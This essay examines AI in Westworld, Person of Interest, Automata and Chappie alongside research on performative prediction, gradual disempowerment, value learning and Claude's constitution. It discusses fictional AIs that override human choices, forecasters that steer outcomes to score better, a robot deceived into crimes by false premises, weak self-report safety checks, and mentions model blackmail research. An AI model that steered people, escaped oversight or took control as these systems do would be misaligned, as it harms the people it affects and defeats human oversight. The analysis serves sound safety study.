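Serac thinks the alternative is the end of civilization. As a boy he saw a nuclear blast destroy Paris. In the finale, Caleb asks Rehoboam what will happen if he carries out Dolores's plan for a revolution, and it forecasts a population collapse. TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020) quotes Serac defending his position: "I lived in the chaos", and now "I choose to obey". He means this literally, since Rehoboam gives him instructions and picks most of his words, as Doux Reviews points out.

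Samaritan's defenders can point to the day without crime. If an AI can prevent every murder for a day, people will die if it is stopped from doing so again, and anyone who objects should have to explain why those lives matter less than the objection. Greer holds himself to the same reasoning. In ".exe" he locks himself in a room with Finch and lets Samaritan remove the oxygen, because he has worked out that only Finch can release the virus that would destroy Samaritan.

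In both shows, the objection to an AI steering society is that it takes away free will. Doux Reviews concludes that nothing about the world Serac built is free, and io9 describes Samaritan as having fewer qualms than the Machine about overriding people's choices. Caleb loses his freedom when employers close off his options because of Rehoboam's prediction, without telling him or letting him argue. The prediction alone would not make him less free, just as an old friend could predict his lunch order every day without limiting what he can order.

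Serac could reply that poverty and bad schools also limit people's options, and that extinction would leave them with none. If the choice were between Rehoboam and extinction, many people would probably take Rehoboam. The case for Rehoboam therefore depends largely on whether its forecasts are right, which is very hard to find out when the system has so much influence.

### A forecast that makes itself true

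Dolores's complaint about Caleb's score is that it is what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call *performative*: acting on the forecast changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Their example is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper came out in February 2020, a month before the season began, so the similarity is coincidental.

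The problem itself is much older. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would always spoil itself by changing what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that he was too pessimistic. Write R(p) for the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast comes true if

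R(p) = p

A value of p that satisfies this is called a *fixed point*. At least one exists if R is continuous, meaning a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

A fixed point can still be a terrible result. Suppose a man has a 40% risk of being out of work and in debt within ten years if employers treat him normally. Employers refuse to hire anyone with a risk score above 50%, and without work his risk is 70%.

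| Score | Employers' response | Actual risk | After retraining on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Hire him | 40% | Stays at 40% |
| 60% | Refuse him | 70% | Rises to 70% |
| 70% | Refuse him | 70% | Stays at 70% |

Both 40% and 70% are fixed points. If a system mistakenly scores 1,000 such men at 70%, about 700 of them will fail, and an auditor who compares scores with results will find the system accurate. A score of 40% would have been just as accurate, with 300 fewer failures. (R jumps at 50% in this example, so the 1954 theorem doesn't apply, but fixed points can exist without it.)

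Perdomo and colleagues extend the definition from a single forecast to a whole model. If D(θ) stands for the data that people generate while model θ is in use, a model θ* is *performatively stable* when

θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ

where Risk is the model's average error on those data. In other words, no other model would fit the world that θ* has produced any better, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is suitably well behaved. A hiring cutoff is the sort of abrupt response that this guarantee doesn't cover, which is why the man's future depends on the system's first guess.

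Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. Serac seems to be in exactly this situation. He has decades of evidence about a world that Rehoboam runs, but almost none about a world that it doesn't run, which is the world the forecast of collapse describes.

Rewarding a system for accuracy could make matters worse. A common penalty squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting failure as 1 and success as 0. For a correct forecast of p, the average penalty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 at 40% and 0.21 at 70%. The system therefore scores slightly better if it ruins the man, because his future becomes easier to predict. The penalty would be zero if he were certain to fail or certain to succeed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of improving a score *steering*, as opposed to learning. Rehoboam's treatment of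 outliers looks like pure steering, though the show gives Serac a different motive.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers this danger for AI forecasters in general. It suggests that an AI could be safer if it reached a fixed point, a forecast that stays accurate once people react to it, through a procedure such as repeated retraining rather than by picking the one that earned the best score. The AI would then have no motive to steer, but its starting point would still decide which forecast came true, so this wouldn't help a man whose first forecast happened to be 60%.

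*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel in medicine. A hypothetical hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation. The patients whom radiation would have helped don't get it and die sooner, so the model gets better at telling the two groups apart.

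A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. When Reese stops a murder, the Machine's prediction of it becomes false, and an auditor who only counted correct predictions would mark it as an error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore warn against judging a model by its accuracy after people start using it. They also prove that, in the setting they study, a model whose probabilities are right both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions. The 40% score, for example, made no difference because employers were going to hire the man anyway.

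Dolores could still be wrong about Caleb. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and Caleb might have been just as likely to kill himself in a better job. Serac has the means to test this by hiring a random selection of people with bad scores and seeing what happens to them. The correction makes such a test impossible, because nobody can check a forecast about someone Samaritan has killed.

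### The shows as surveillance fiction

Apart from Dolores's remark, neither series spends much time on whether the forecasts are accurate. The Machine's numbers nearly always belong to someone in real danger, and that accuracy bothers scholars who study surveillance. Grondin and Hogue argue in *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance* that the series feeds the hype about big data as a cure-all and makes surveillance seem ordinary. A curator's note in MediaCommons' *Terror TV and Person of Interest* makes a similar complaint about the last season, where the Machine takes on Root's appearance and gives lessons in noble sacrifice. The note argues that this restores viewers' faith in automated security just after Samaritan has shaken it. The criticism seems fair, since the AI that the series presents as the good alternative to Samaritan also watches everyone.

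Trapero-Llobera (2020), in *Tales from the cyborg society*, is kinder to the series. She draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the panopticon as a model of modern power. The panopticon is a prison design in which guards can see into every cell, and prisoners behave because they never know when anyone is looking. She reads Samaritan as a "superpanopticon" under a non-human dictator, and values the series for showing how citizens help to build one without realizing it.

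The older model fits Samaritan badly, since people who don't know about a watcher can't behave well out of fear of it. It better fits *Psycho-Pass*, a Japanese animated series that Trapero-Llobera discusses alongside *Person of Interest*. There, everyone knows that an AI scans them for criminal tendencies and assigns their place in society. She notes that stress often raises a person's score, and that the system's rigid rules then leave no way back. The victim of a crime could therefore look like a criminal to the system.

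### Gradual disempowerment

Samaritan and Rehoboam each have a plan and a loyal human partner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even to AI that had neither. It says that governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. It would lose that reason if AI did the work and tax revenue came from AI instead.

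This could happen without any AI seeking power. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money to change laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the losses in each area would make losses in the others harder to resist, until people could no longer influence what happened to them.

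Employers in *Westworld* behave much as this argument predicts. They use Rehoboam's scores because the scores are useful, and few of them intend to give it control of the world. But Samaritan and Rehoboam are each a single machine that the heroes can destroy. Gradual disempowerment would involve thousands of separate systems, each doing what its owners had asked, so there would be no single machine to switch off.

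*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, doubts that everyone would lose out. Even if wages vanished, some humans would still own the companies and collect the profits. Presidents and chief executives could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to coordinate. The critic therefore expects either a small elite with enormous power or misaligned AIs, and guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than those outcomes. The notes also question whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since refusing to do so might be a mistake if the AI is aligned and more competent than people.

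Serac is a difficult case for this view because he is a trillionaire who could have kept his power but gave it to a machine out of fear. He is fictional, though, and no one in the drama establishes whether Rehoboam was telling him the truth. The critic's optimism assumes that leaders have an adviser they can trust. It also depends on what "aligned" means, because an AI that faithfully serves its owner may do nothing for the people its owner no longer needs.

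Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also objects that the argument's feedback loops only make things worse, and that it has society slide toward disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to new technology. *Westworld* supports the second objection, since riots break out when Dolores sends everyone their own forecast. In *Person of Interest* only a handful of people resist, but hardly anyone else knows there is anything to resist.

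Jedlička argues that people's expectations of AI can change the outcome, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. A warning about disempowerment might alarm enough people to prevent it, and would then look like a bad prediction. Kulveit and colleagues would welcome that, but they doubt that opposition will stay effective for long, since a strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers.

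## Fixed rules and learned values in Automata and Chappie

Samaritan had few of the limits that Finch put on the Machine, and none of his teaching. Two films from the middle of the decade each show one of these methods. In *Automata* (2014), every robot has the same two built-in rules. In *Chappie* (2015), a robot starts with no knowledge and learns its values from whoever is raising it.

### Two protocols from a mind nobody understood

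*Automata*, by the Spanish director Gabe Ibáñez, takes place in the 2040s, after solar flares have killed more than 99% of humanity. The survivors rely on robots called Pilgrims, made by a corporation named ROC. The film's opening text, reproduced in We Are Movie Geeks' *WAMG Talks To AUTOMATA Director Gabe Ibáñez* (2014), lists two protocols. The first "prevents the robot from harming any form of life", and the second "prevents the robot from altering itself or other robots".

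Before the Pilgrims, engineers in *Automata* built an AI with no protocols and no cap on its computing power. According to Barry's *Automata Movie Plot and Ending Explained*, they could talk with it for eight days, but on the ninth it had become too intelligent for them to follow. They had it design the Pilgrims' protocols, then shut it down and imposed a capability limit by keeping every later robot much less intelligent. ROC trusts the protocols because no human has been clever enough to break them. Since no human is clever enough to check them either, ROC had little chance of finding any gap the AI might have left.

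The protocols resemble the three laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which Ibáñez read as a child. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people unless that would break the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Ibáñez told Thompson, in *TR Interview*, that he kept only the first law and changed it. His version covers all life, and he added a ban on self-modification.

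Thompson asked whether "any form of life" included plants, flies and bacteria. Ibáñez replied that the protocol was a general law to help the story along and define the robots as moral. Taken literally, the protocol would stop Pilgrims from working as nurses, as some do in the film, because cleaning a wound kills bacteria.

### Why ban self-modification as well

The first protocol bans a robot from harming others, and the second limits how it can change. The second protocol therefore keeps the first in place and holds the robot's intelligence at the level ROC chose. Without it, a robot could delete the ban on harm. That ban is still needed because a robot unable to change its original program could otherwise kill people while following it.

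Dr. Dupré, who alters robots illegally, explains the danger of a robot without the second protocol to Jacq Vaucan, an insurance investigator for ROC. She tells him that evolution took about seven million years to get from an ape's brain to his, but such a robot could cover the same distance in a few weeks. If it took three weeks, that would be about 120 million times as fast. *Uncanny Faces* (Madrid, 2021) quotes Dupré calling the second protocol "the only limitation" the robot has.

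Dupré then puts a processor that lacks the second protocol into a robot named Cleo, who begins repairing herself. The film's robots fall into three groups:

| Protocols | Robots | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Ordinary Pilgrims | Work for people and don't repair themselves |
| First only | Cleo and the robots in the desert | Repair themselves and ignore orders, but keep Jacq alive and don't fight back when men shoot them |
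| Neither | A machine that the desert robots build | Pushes a gunman off a cliff to save Jacq |

The desert robots can ignore Jacq because neither protocol requires obedience. They still can't let him die, so the first protocol seems to work like Asimov's clause about inaction, although the opening text includes no such clause.

The third group shows how much depends on the second protocol. Robots that cannot harm anyone build a robot that can, which is close to Omohundro's point that a machine averse to modifying itself could still build a second program to do the job. The protocol forbids altering robots, but building a new one is arguably not an alteration, so even an ordinary Pilgrim might be free to do it.

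Jacq spends much of Automata looking for the person who removed the second protocol, but no person did. People had deliberately tried to break it and failed. A Pilgrim tells Jacq that "it just happened the way it happened to you". This makes some sense, because a robot that obeys the second protocol can't choose to remove it, so the first breach would have to be an accident, like a mutation. In dialogue on IMDb, though, a robot takes credit, saying "I enhanced them." Perhaps the accident came first and the improvements later.

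The machine with neither protocol could easily kill Jacq, but it doesn't. Barry thinks the machine has seen how Jacq treats Cleo and judged him to be an ally. If so, it spares him because of something it learned.

### What Chappie learns in five days

In *Chappie*, directed by Neill Blomkamp, robots do much of the police work in Johannesburg. Deon, the engineer who designed them, has written software for a humanlike mind, but his boss won't let him test it. He takes a wrecked police robot, and three criminals named Ninja, Yolandi and Amerika kidnap him and make him install the software in it. They owe a gangster called Hippo 20 million rand and have a week to pay. The robot, Chappie, wakes up knowing nothing, and its battery, which nobody can replace, will last five days.

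Chappie's teachers want different things, as Carpini's (2020) scene-by-scene account in *Humandroid* shows. Yolandi teaches him words, has him call her Mommy and tells him that what matters is inside. Deon brings him paints and a book about a black sheep, and makes him promise to commit no crimes. Ninja hands him a gun, which frightens him. To teach him how bad the outside world is, Ninja then abandons him among youths who beat him with iron pipes and throw a firebomb at him.

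Chappie keeps the promise at first. When Ninja again tells him to shoot, he refuses, saying, "I can't shoot people. Chappie no crimes" (quoted on Movie Mistakes).

Amerika gets round Chappie's promise by changing what he believes about the weapon. He tells Chappie that he needn't use a gun because a knife just makes people "sleep", and Chappie soon becomes an excellent shot with throwing blades. Ninja uses the same method for car theft, telling Chappie that a bad man has stolen Daddy's car. Chappie terrifies the first driver and wrecks the car, then learns to bring cars back intact while accusing their owners of theft. Neither lie changes what Chappie wants, and he believes he is keeping his promise.

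The gang's main plan, robbing an armored van, is harder to disguise. Chappie recognizes it as a crime and refuses. Later he comes across a dead dog, and Ninja tells him that anyone who doesn't fight ends up the same way. Ninja also reveals that Chappie's battery is running out and claims that a new body will be expensive. Chappie gives in, this time knowingly breaking his promise to survive. During the robbery, he throws ninja stars at the guards to make them sleep. One of them begs for his life, and Chappie can't understand why.

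Finch's chess lessons give the Machine a reason not to sacrifice people, whereas Deon gets a promise from Chappie without making sure he knows what a crime is. But a built-in rule could fail in the same way, because it protects people only from harm the robot recognizes. A Pilgrim that believed knives made people sleep could stab someone without knowing it was breaking the first protocol.

### How a learner can draw the wrong lesson

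*Value learning* means working out what people want from what they do. One mathematical version is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) credits to a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir. Its central formula is

P(values | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | values) × P(values)

P(values) is how likely the learner thought each set of values was before it watched anyone. P(behavior | values) is the probability that someone with those values would act as the learner observed. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner multiplies the two numbers for each set of values and scales the results to add up to 100%. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the method needs both a starting belief and a model of how behavior depends on values.

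*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a common model for the second part:

P(action | values) = e^(c × Q(action)) ÷ the sum of e^(c × Q) over all available actions

Q is how well a given action turns out by the person's own values. The number c is how strongly the learner assumes the person chooses well. If c is zero, the learner treats every choice as random and learns nothing from it.

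Suppose a learner watches a gang whose members either like or dislike stealing, and starts with a 20% belief that they like it. If they like stealing, they value a theft 2.2 points more than walking away and, with c at 1, steal 90% of the time. If they dislike it, they value a theft 2.2 points less than walking away and steal 10% of the time. Each theft is therefore about nine times as likely if they like stealing.

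When we add Hippo, who will hurt the gang if they don't pay, walking away loses them 4.4 points. People who dislike stealing now come out 2.2 points ahead by stealing, so they steal 90% of the time too, and people who like it almost always steal. The table shows the learner's belief that the gang likes stealing. All the numbers are invented.

| Thefts seen | Learner that doesn't know about Hippo | Learner that does |
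|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 69% | 22% |
| 2 | 95% | 24% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 25% |

Both learners apply the formula correctly to the same thefts. If the gang hates stealing, each theft makes the first learner more confident in the wrong answer, because its model of behavior leaves out the threat.

Trusting the gang less only delays the mistake, since with c at 0.5 the first learner still reaches 87% after three thefts. A firmer starting belief, which is roughly what Deon tries to give Chappie, also delays it. A learner that began at 1 in 1,000 would reach 42% after three thefts and 87% after four. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds* lists the ability to learn from imperfect teachers as an advantage of the method, but the model treats their errors as random slips, while Hippo's threat pushes all the gang's choices in the same direction.

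Watching the gang in a different situation would help more. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose to start the next demonstration wherever that would most reduce its uncertainty. The learner that knows about Hippo could ask to see the gang after the debt is paid. If they then walked past an unlocked car, its belief that they like stealing would fall from 25% to about 4%.

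A robot can infer its teachers' values correctly and still not become good. If the gang likes stealing, a robot that learns and adopts its values becomes a thief. The formula estimates what the teachers want, but someone still has to decide whose values the robot should learn, and Deon and Ninja fight over that decision. Christianity Today describes Chappie as wanting to do good but learning to do bad. He ends up better than most of his teachers, since he beats a man who tortured him and then forgives him. RetroZap attributes the best of what he learns to Yolandi's kindness.

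### Where the directors got their ideas

Ibáñez told Price (2014), in *Director Gabe Ibanez on the Creation of His Powerful Sci-Fi Film Automata*, that his influences included Asimov, the technological singularity (the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence), and a news story about a 3D printer that could make most of the parts for another printer. He told Screen Daily that he had read the story five years earlier, so the film's first idea predates Bostrom's 2012 paper. In *Interview* (moore, 2014), he said that a machine able to build other machines might become more intelligent than people within days, and called this "a real danger".

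This is a documented link to the wider debate about runaway AI, but not to alignment research, since Ibáñez doesn't mention any of its researchers. Madrid traces the singularity idea to the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. She adds that the story takes place in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for the singularity, although other accounts of the film give 2044.

Ibáñez also sided with the robots. He told ScreenAnarchy's *AUTOMATA Director Gabe Ibáñez Talks Banderas, Robots, And The Future* (2014) that he wanted audiences to see them in a positive light. He told FreakSugar that "robot" comes from a Czech word for slave and that machines become slaves when they become self-aware. On this view, the second protocol keeps the robots enslaved. If Pilgrims are conscious but might become dangerous without the protocol, it could both enslave them and be a sensible precaution. Ibáñez avoids choosing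 between the two by sending the surviving free robots to a place too radioactive for people to follow.

Blomkamp was less worried than Ibáñez. Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence* concludes from his interviews that he thought fear of robots was overblown and that people should look to AI for help with their problems. The film's publicists offered journalists interviews with a Caltech roboticist, but he hadn't consulted on the film. Blomkamp based *Chappie* on his own short film about a police robot from a decade earlier, and finished the main shoot in February 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out. The film therefore resembles the idea of value learning but didn't draw on it. The Conversation's *Chappie suggests it's time to think about the rights of robots* still used the film's release to bring up the warnings of Stephen Hawking,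 Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

Critics liked neither film much. The University of Zaragoza's *Parting Ways* criticizes *Automata* for borrowing too heavily from *Blade Runner*, but Ibáñez told Thompson that his models were mostly science fiction films of the 1960s and 1970s. The *Strange Horizons* reviewer thought *Automata* showed clearly why people seldom talk about Spanish science fiction films.

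Critics fault both the science and the story of *Chappie*. The Psychologist objects that great intelligence doesn't bring emotional self-awareness and that nobody can write consciousness into a data file. Discover likewise places the film among stories that treat consciousness as a solvable programming problem. RetroZap criticizes the film for having too many themes to explore any of them properly. The objections about consciousness are reasonable, but they don't affect what the film shows about learning, because Amerika's lie about the knife would work just as well on a robot that felt nothing.

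### Reasons and firm rules in Claude's constitution

Anthropic faced a real version of the choice between rules and taught values when it wrote a constitution for its Claude models. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources as varied as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that, with this version, Claude struggled to apply the company's guidelines to new situations.

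The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* mostly explains reasons. The company writes that it wants Claude to understand its situation so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to act well in situations those rules would fail to anticipate. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, both to produce synthetic training data and to rank Claude's answers.

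Anthropic kept some firm rules, which it calls hard constraints. For example, Claude must never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) highlights a ban on helping to "kill or disempower" humanity. These rules are much narrower than the Pilgrims' ban on harming any form of life. Anthropic also tries to explain them so that Claude will understand and ideally agree with the reasons, whereas the Pilgrims' rules came from a mind whose reasons nobody could follow.

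Chappie would have had some protection from Amerika if he had understood that his promise was meant to keep him from hurting people. He might then have asked whether anyone ever woke up from a knife wound. But an AI that understands the reasons for a rule can still believe a lie about the facts. Firm rules have this problem too. They leave less room for a clever argument that a case is an exception, but Claude still has to recognize that a request would help someone make a bioweapon, and a person could present it as vaccine research or split it into harmless-looking questions.

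Training on explanations seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by training models on documents about Claude's principles, but they also included stories about admirable AIs, so the explanations may not account for the whole reduction. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its models for specialized uses don't fully fit it.

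## Westworld's hosts and the effects of changing their code

Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy based *Westworld* (HBO, 2016–2022) on Michael Crichton's 1973 film about a theme park where rich guests act out Western adventures, many of them violent, among humanlike robots called hosts. Before the series aired, Nolan told io9 that the AI's consciousness would depend on its physical form much more than in *Person of Interest*. An engineer can change a host's character in seconds by moving a slider, whereas Chappie picks up his values over five days of lessons. The first two seasons (2016 and 2018) are largely about people editing the hosts' minds, which they only partly understand.

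### How the park controls its hosts

Each host follows a *loop*, a script for the day that leaves some room to improvise. Dolores, a rancher's daughter, rides into town for supplies, meets a gunfighter named Teddy, and goes home to find bandits murdering her family. Staff then wipe her memory, and she repeats the loop. In the Rubin Museum's *How memory relates to consciousness*, a scientific adviser to the series points out that nobody who went through such a reset could detect it, so the viewer's own life might have restarted last night.

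Engineers carry a tablet that shows each host's scores on traits such as empathy, cruelty and "bulk apperception" (roughly, general intelligence), and they can raise or lower any score. Spoken commands freeze a host, turn off its emotions or start a diagnostic interview, in which the host answers questions about itself.

The interviews are a weak safeguard because they treat a host's description of itself as evidence that it is safe. Dolores says she would never hurt a living thing, and the next morning she swats a fly. It can also be hard to tell a host's thoughts from its scripted lines. When Dolores describes her grief unusually well, the head programmer, Bernard, asks whether the staff wrote that for her. She replies, "In part. I adapted it from a scripted dialogue about love," according to dialogue on IMDb.

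Another problem with the trait scores is that the tablet can set each one exactly without showing how the host will feel about the result. In the second season, Dolores is leading a revolt and thinks Teddy is too gentle to survive it, so she has a technician make him ruthless. Teddy then fights as she wanted, but he eventually shoots himself because he can't bear what she has made him.

### The reveries update

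At the start of the series, the park's co-founder, Robert Ford, updates the hosts with small gestures called reveries, such as a finger brushed across the lips, each tied to an old memory. A wiped host keeps its memories until something overwrites them, but it can't reach them. The update lets the host draw on them slightly, like a subconscious.

The stated purpose of the code change is to make the hosts more lifelike, which is plausible. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes an experiment in which characters run by a language model behaved most believably when they had the full memory system. Those characters also made mistakes, such as forgetting about a party they had heard of.

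The staff get several warnings about the reveries:

| What happens | What the staff do |
|---|---|
| A sheriff malfunctions | Leave the update in other hosts to help find the fault |
| A bandit, Walter, turns on his own gang | Recall every updated host for checks |
| Dolores's father, Peter, finds a photograph of the outside world and whispers to her | Retire Peter and Walter, and send the rest back |
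| A programmer notices that Walter's victims had killed him in earlier storylines | Keep the other hosts in the park |

Most of these responses treat the trouble as a fault in particular hosts. The checks show whether a host follows its script and gives the right answers, but a host could do both while remembering things it shouldn't. Retiring Peter also comes too late, because Dolores repeats his whispered line to another host, Maeve, whose memories also start to return.

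Two executives later blame the reveries openly and stage a demonstration, which Refinery29 (2016) recounts. A male host beats another host, Clementine, who perceives him as human. Staff wipe her memory, but when he comes back she kills him. The executives have rigged the test to get rid of Ford, and they are caught. They are roughly right about the reveries, but the hosts that are really affected go unnoticed.

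The finale reveals that Ford expected the reveries to cause much worse than odd gestures. He wanted the hosts to become conscious and gave them the means to fight back. Because he intended the effects that the staff took for an accident, the reveries are a poor example of a software error, though a good example of how staff can explain away the symptoms of one.

The step from memory to consciousness is also doubtful. David Eagleman, a neuroscientist who advised the series, said in the interview *'Westworld' Science Advisor Talks Brains and AI* that a computer has memory without consciousness or free will. But even without consciousness, a host could record who had shot it and shoot that person before being shot again.

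### Jaynes's bicameral mind

The series takes its theory of consciousness from the American psychologist Julian Jaynes. According to Patches (2016), in the Julian Jaynes Society's *Westworld & The Bicameral Mind* (2016), Ford's late partner, Arnold, pictured a host's mind as a pyramid, with memory at the bottom, then improvisation, then self-interest, and a top level he never reached. Arnold let the hosts hear their programming as an inner voice. The same piece quotes Ford's explanation that Arnold hoped "in time, their own voice would take over". In the finale, Dolores realizes that the voice she took for Arnold's is her own.

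Jaynes argued in a 1976 book that human consciousness began in much the same way, and surprisingly recently. Moore (2021), in *They Were Noble Automatons Who Knew Not What They Did*, sets out the theory:

1. From about 9000 BC, people had a *bicameral*, or two-chambered, mind, in which one part made decisions and the other followed them. Neither was conscious.
2. Habit covered ordinary life. When it failed, the deciding part issued a command, which the person heard as the voice of a god.
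3. These voices kept order in settlements that had grown too large for a ruler to oversee in person.
4. Societies became still more complex, and writing weakened the voices, since a person can walk away from a written law.
5. People began to experience decisions as their own, which for Jaynes marks the start of consciousness.

His main evidence is the difference between two Greek epics. In the *Iliad*, gods tell people what to do, while in the later *Odyssey*, people increasingly decide for themselves.

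Scholars have received Jaynes's theory with interest and a lot of doubt. Cavanna, Trimble and colleagues call it speculative in *The "bicameral mind" 30 years on*, and Moore calls it "important (if flawed)". The philosopher Ned Block objected that the ancients probably had minds like ours but a different theory about them. A poet who credits a god with a sudden idea may be explaining it differently than we would. Critics also note that Jaynes relied heavily on texts from the Near and Middle East. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more sympathetic and accepted that consciousness might have emerged fairly late, under social pressure.

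The Julian Jaynes Society replies in *Myth 6* that brain imaging has largely confirmed Jaynes's predictions about how people hear voices. Even if it has, evidence about hallucinations in living people doesn't show that Bronze Age soldiers weren't conscious.

Bernard thinks scholars have debunked the theory, and Ford answers that it may fail as an account of the human mind and still work as a plan for building an artificial one. Ford's answer is reasonable, since engineers don't have to copy how the human mind developed. But Block's objection also applies to Dolores, who may have been conscious all along and only changed her belief about whose voice she was hearing.

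### Whether Maeve chose to leave the train

Maeve, who runs the town's brothel, remembers an earlier role in which she had a daughter. She wakes up in the repair workshop and pressures the technician Felix and his colleague into changing her scores. They raise her intelligence from 14, the most the park allows a host, to 20. She then learns to command other hosts by voice, recruits allies and plans her escape.

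In the finale, Bernard reads Maeve's code and tells her that somebody wrote the escape for her. According to Gizmodo Australia, the mission is called "Mainland Infiltration". Maeve refuses to believe him and boards the train out of the park. Then she sees a mother and daughter, and gets off to find her own child.

Nolan thinks Maeve becomes free at this point. In TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* (2016), he calls it "potentially the first real choice that she's ever made", because Bernard had told her that the next step was to leave. In Uproxx's *Want To Know The Answer To Maeve's 'Westworld' Decision Before 2018?*, Nolan explains that a smooth Steadicam shot follows her onto the train, and that the crew switched to a handheld camera once she could depart from her script. The change shows viewers what the makers intended, but Bernard can't see the camerawork from inside the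 story, so he would need other evidence that she was free.

Leaving the script doesn't prove that a host made a choice. A faulty host would leave it too, and so would one that flipped a coin at every station. Whoever wrote the escape could also have written the later change of heart. Following a script doesn't prove that a host had no choice, either. Nolan says that Dolores chose to kill Ford, although Ford could foresee it and had made it part of his final story. Nolan distinguishes between knowing what a creation will do and dictating it.

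A better test would be to change the facts and see whether Maeve still gets off the train. Because hosts are programs, the park could copy her as she was on the train and change one thing for each copy. One copy might learn that staff had destroyed her daughter years ago, and another that her daughter was waiting on the mainland. If both copies got off, getting off was probably a fixed instruction. If both stayed on board, Maeve's decision to get off depended on her reason for it, at least in these cases.

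A thorough programmer could script a response for each of these cases, but a script that responded sensibly to every change of facts would do most of what people mean by weighing reasons. The test can't show who gave Maeve those reasons. Somebody at the park invented her daughter for a storyline, but humans don't choose their first attachments either, so this alone can't settle whether her reasons are her own.

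One possible test of whether Maeve acts by choice is whether she keeps her attachment to her daughter once she knows its origin and could have it removed. She knows that the park gave her the daughter, and she goes back for her. Dolores passes a similar test when Bernard offers to take away her grief and she asks why she would want that. However, an engineer could also have programmed whatever makes them refuse. Maeve's exit is still fairly good evidence of a choice, mainly because she had heard what the script required and had her own reason to do something else.

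The second season mocks such confidence. Eagleman describes hosts announcing that they have free will while the man who wrote their lines recites the words along with them.

### Advisers, a premiere and AI memory

Eagleman's part in the series is a documented link to neuroscience, but it doesn't connect the plot to research on AI risk. He spent about eight hours with the writers and producers during the first season, debating whether a robot could become sentient and whether anyone has free will. He told Hsu that they "don't really need me" and that he couldn't overrule them, since nobody knows the answers. He also got the show to feature a sensory vest his startup had designed. In 2018, he discussed the series with Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, at a recorded public event (Rubin Museum, 2018).

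Technologists liked *Westworld*. Semafor reports that Nolan held the premiere in San Francisco and that Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the Silicon Valley guests. The date is unclear. 4Wall Entertainment's *Westworld Premiere* (2016) places the first season's premiere in Hollywood, while AiPT!'s *HBO brought Westworld's season 2 premiere and Delos experience to Boston* lists San Francisco among the cities that held events for the second season in 2018. Semafor may mean one of these events or a separate screening. Altman's attendance shows that he was interested in the show, but it isn't evidence that the show influenced OpenAI.

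Nolan made a stronger claim to Semafor in 2025, saying he had spoken directly with people in AI who were basing some of their ideas about memory on the reveries. He didn't name them, and he said he didn't know whether to feel alarmed or flattered.

Published research only slightly supports this. The closest match is ReverieMem, a memory system for AI characters that *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a year after Nolan spoke. The paper opens with a line of Ford's from the series but credits the system's design to three psychological accounts of memory and identity.

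ReverieMem's purpose is also nearly the opposite of the reveries'. It stops a character from using facts the character couldn't know, and in this respect it resembles the park's memory wipes more than Ford's update. Inspector Lestrade, for example, shouldn't confirm something Sherlock Holmes worked out in his absence. Tang and colleagues tested this with 4,386 questions about eight novels. When a question went beyond the character's knowledge, ReverieMem correctly declined to answer 81% of the time, compared with 10% for a basic system that searched the whole book. Without the limits on what each character could see, ReverieMem's score fell to 50%.

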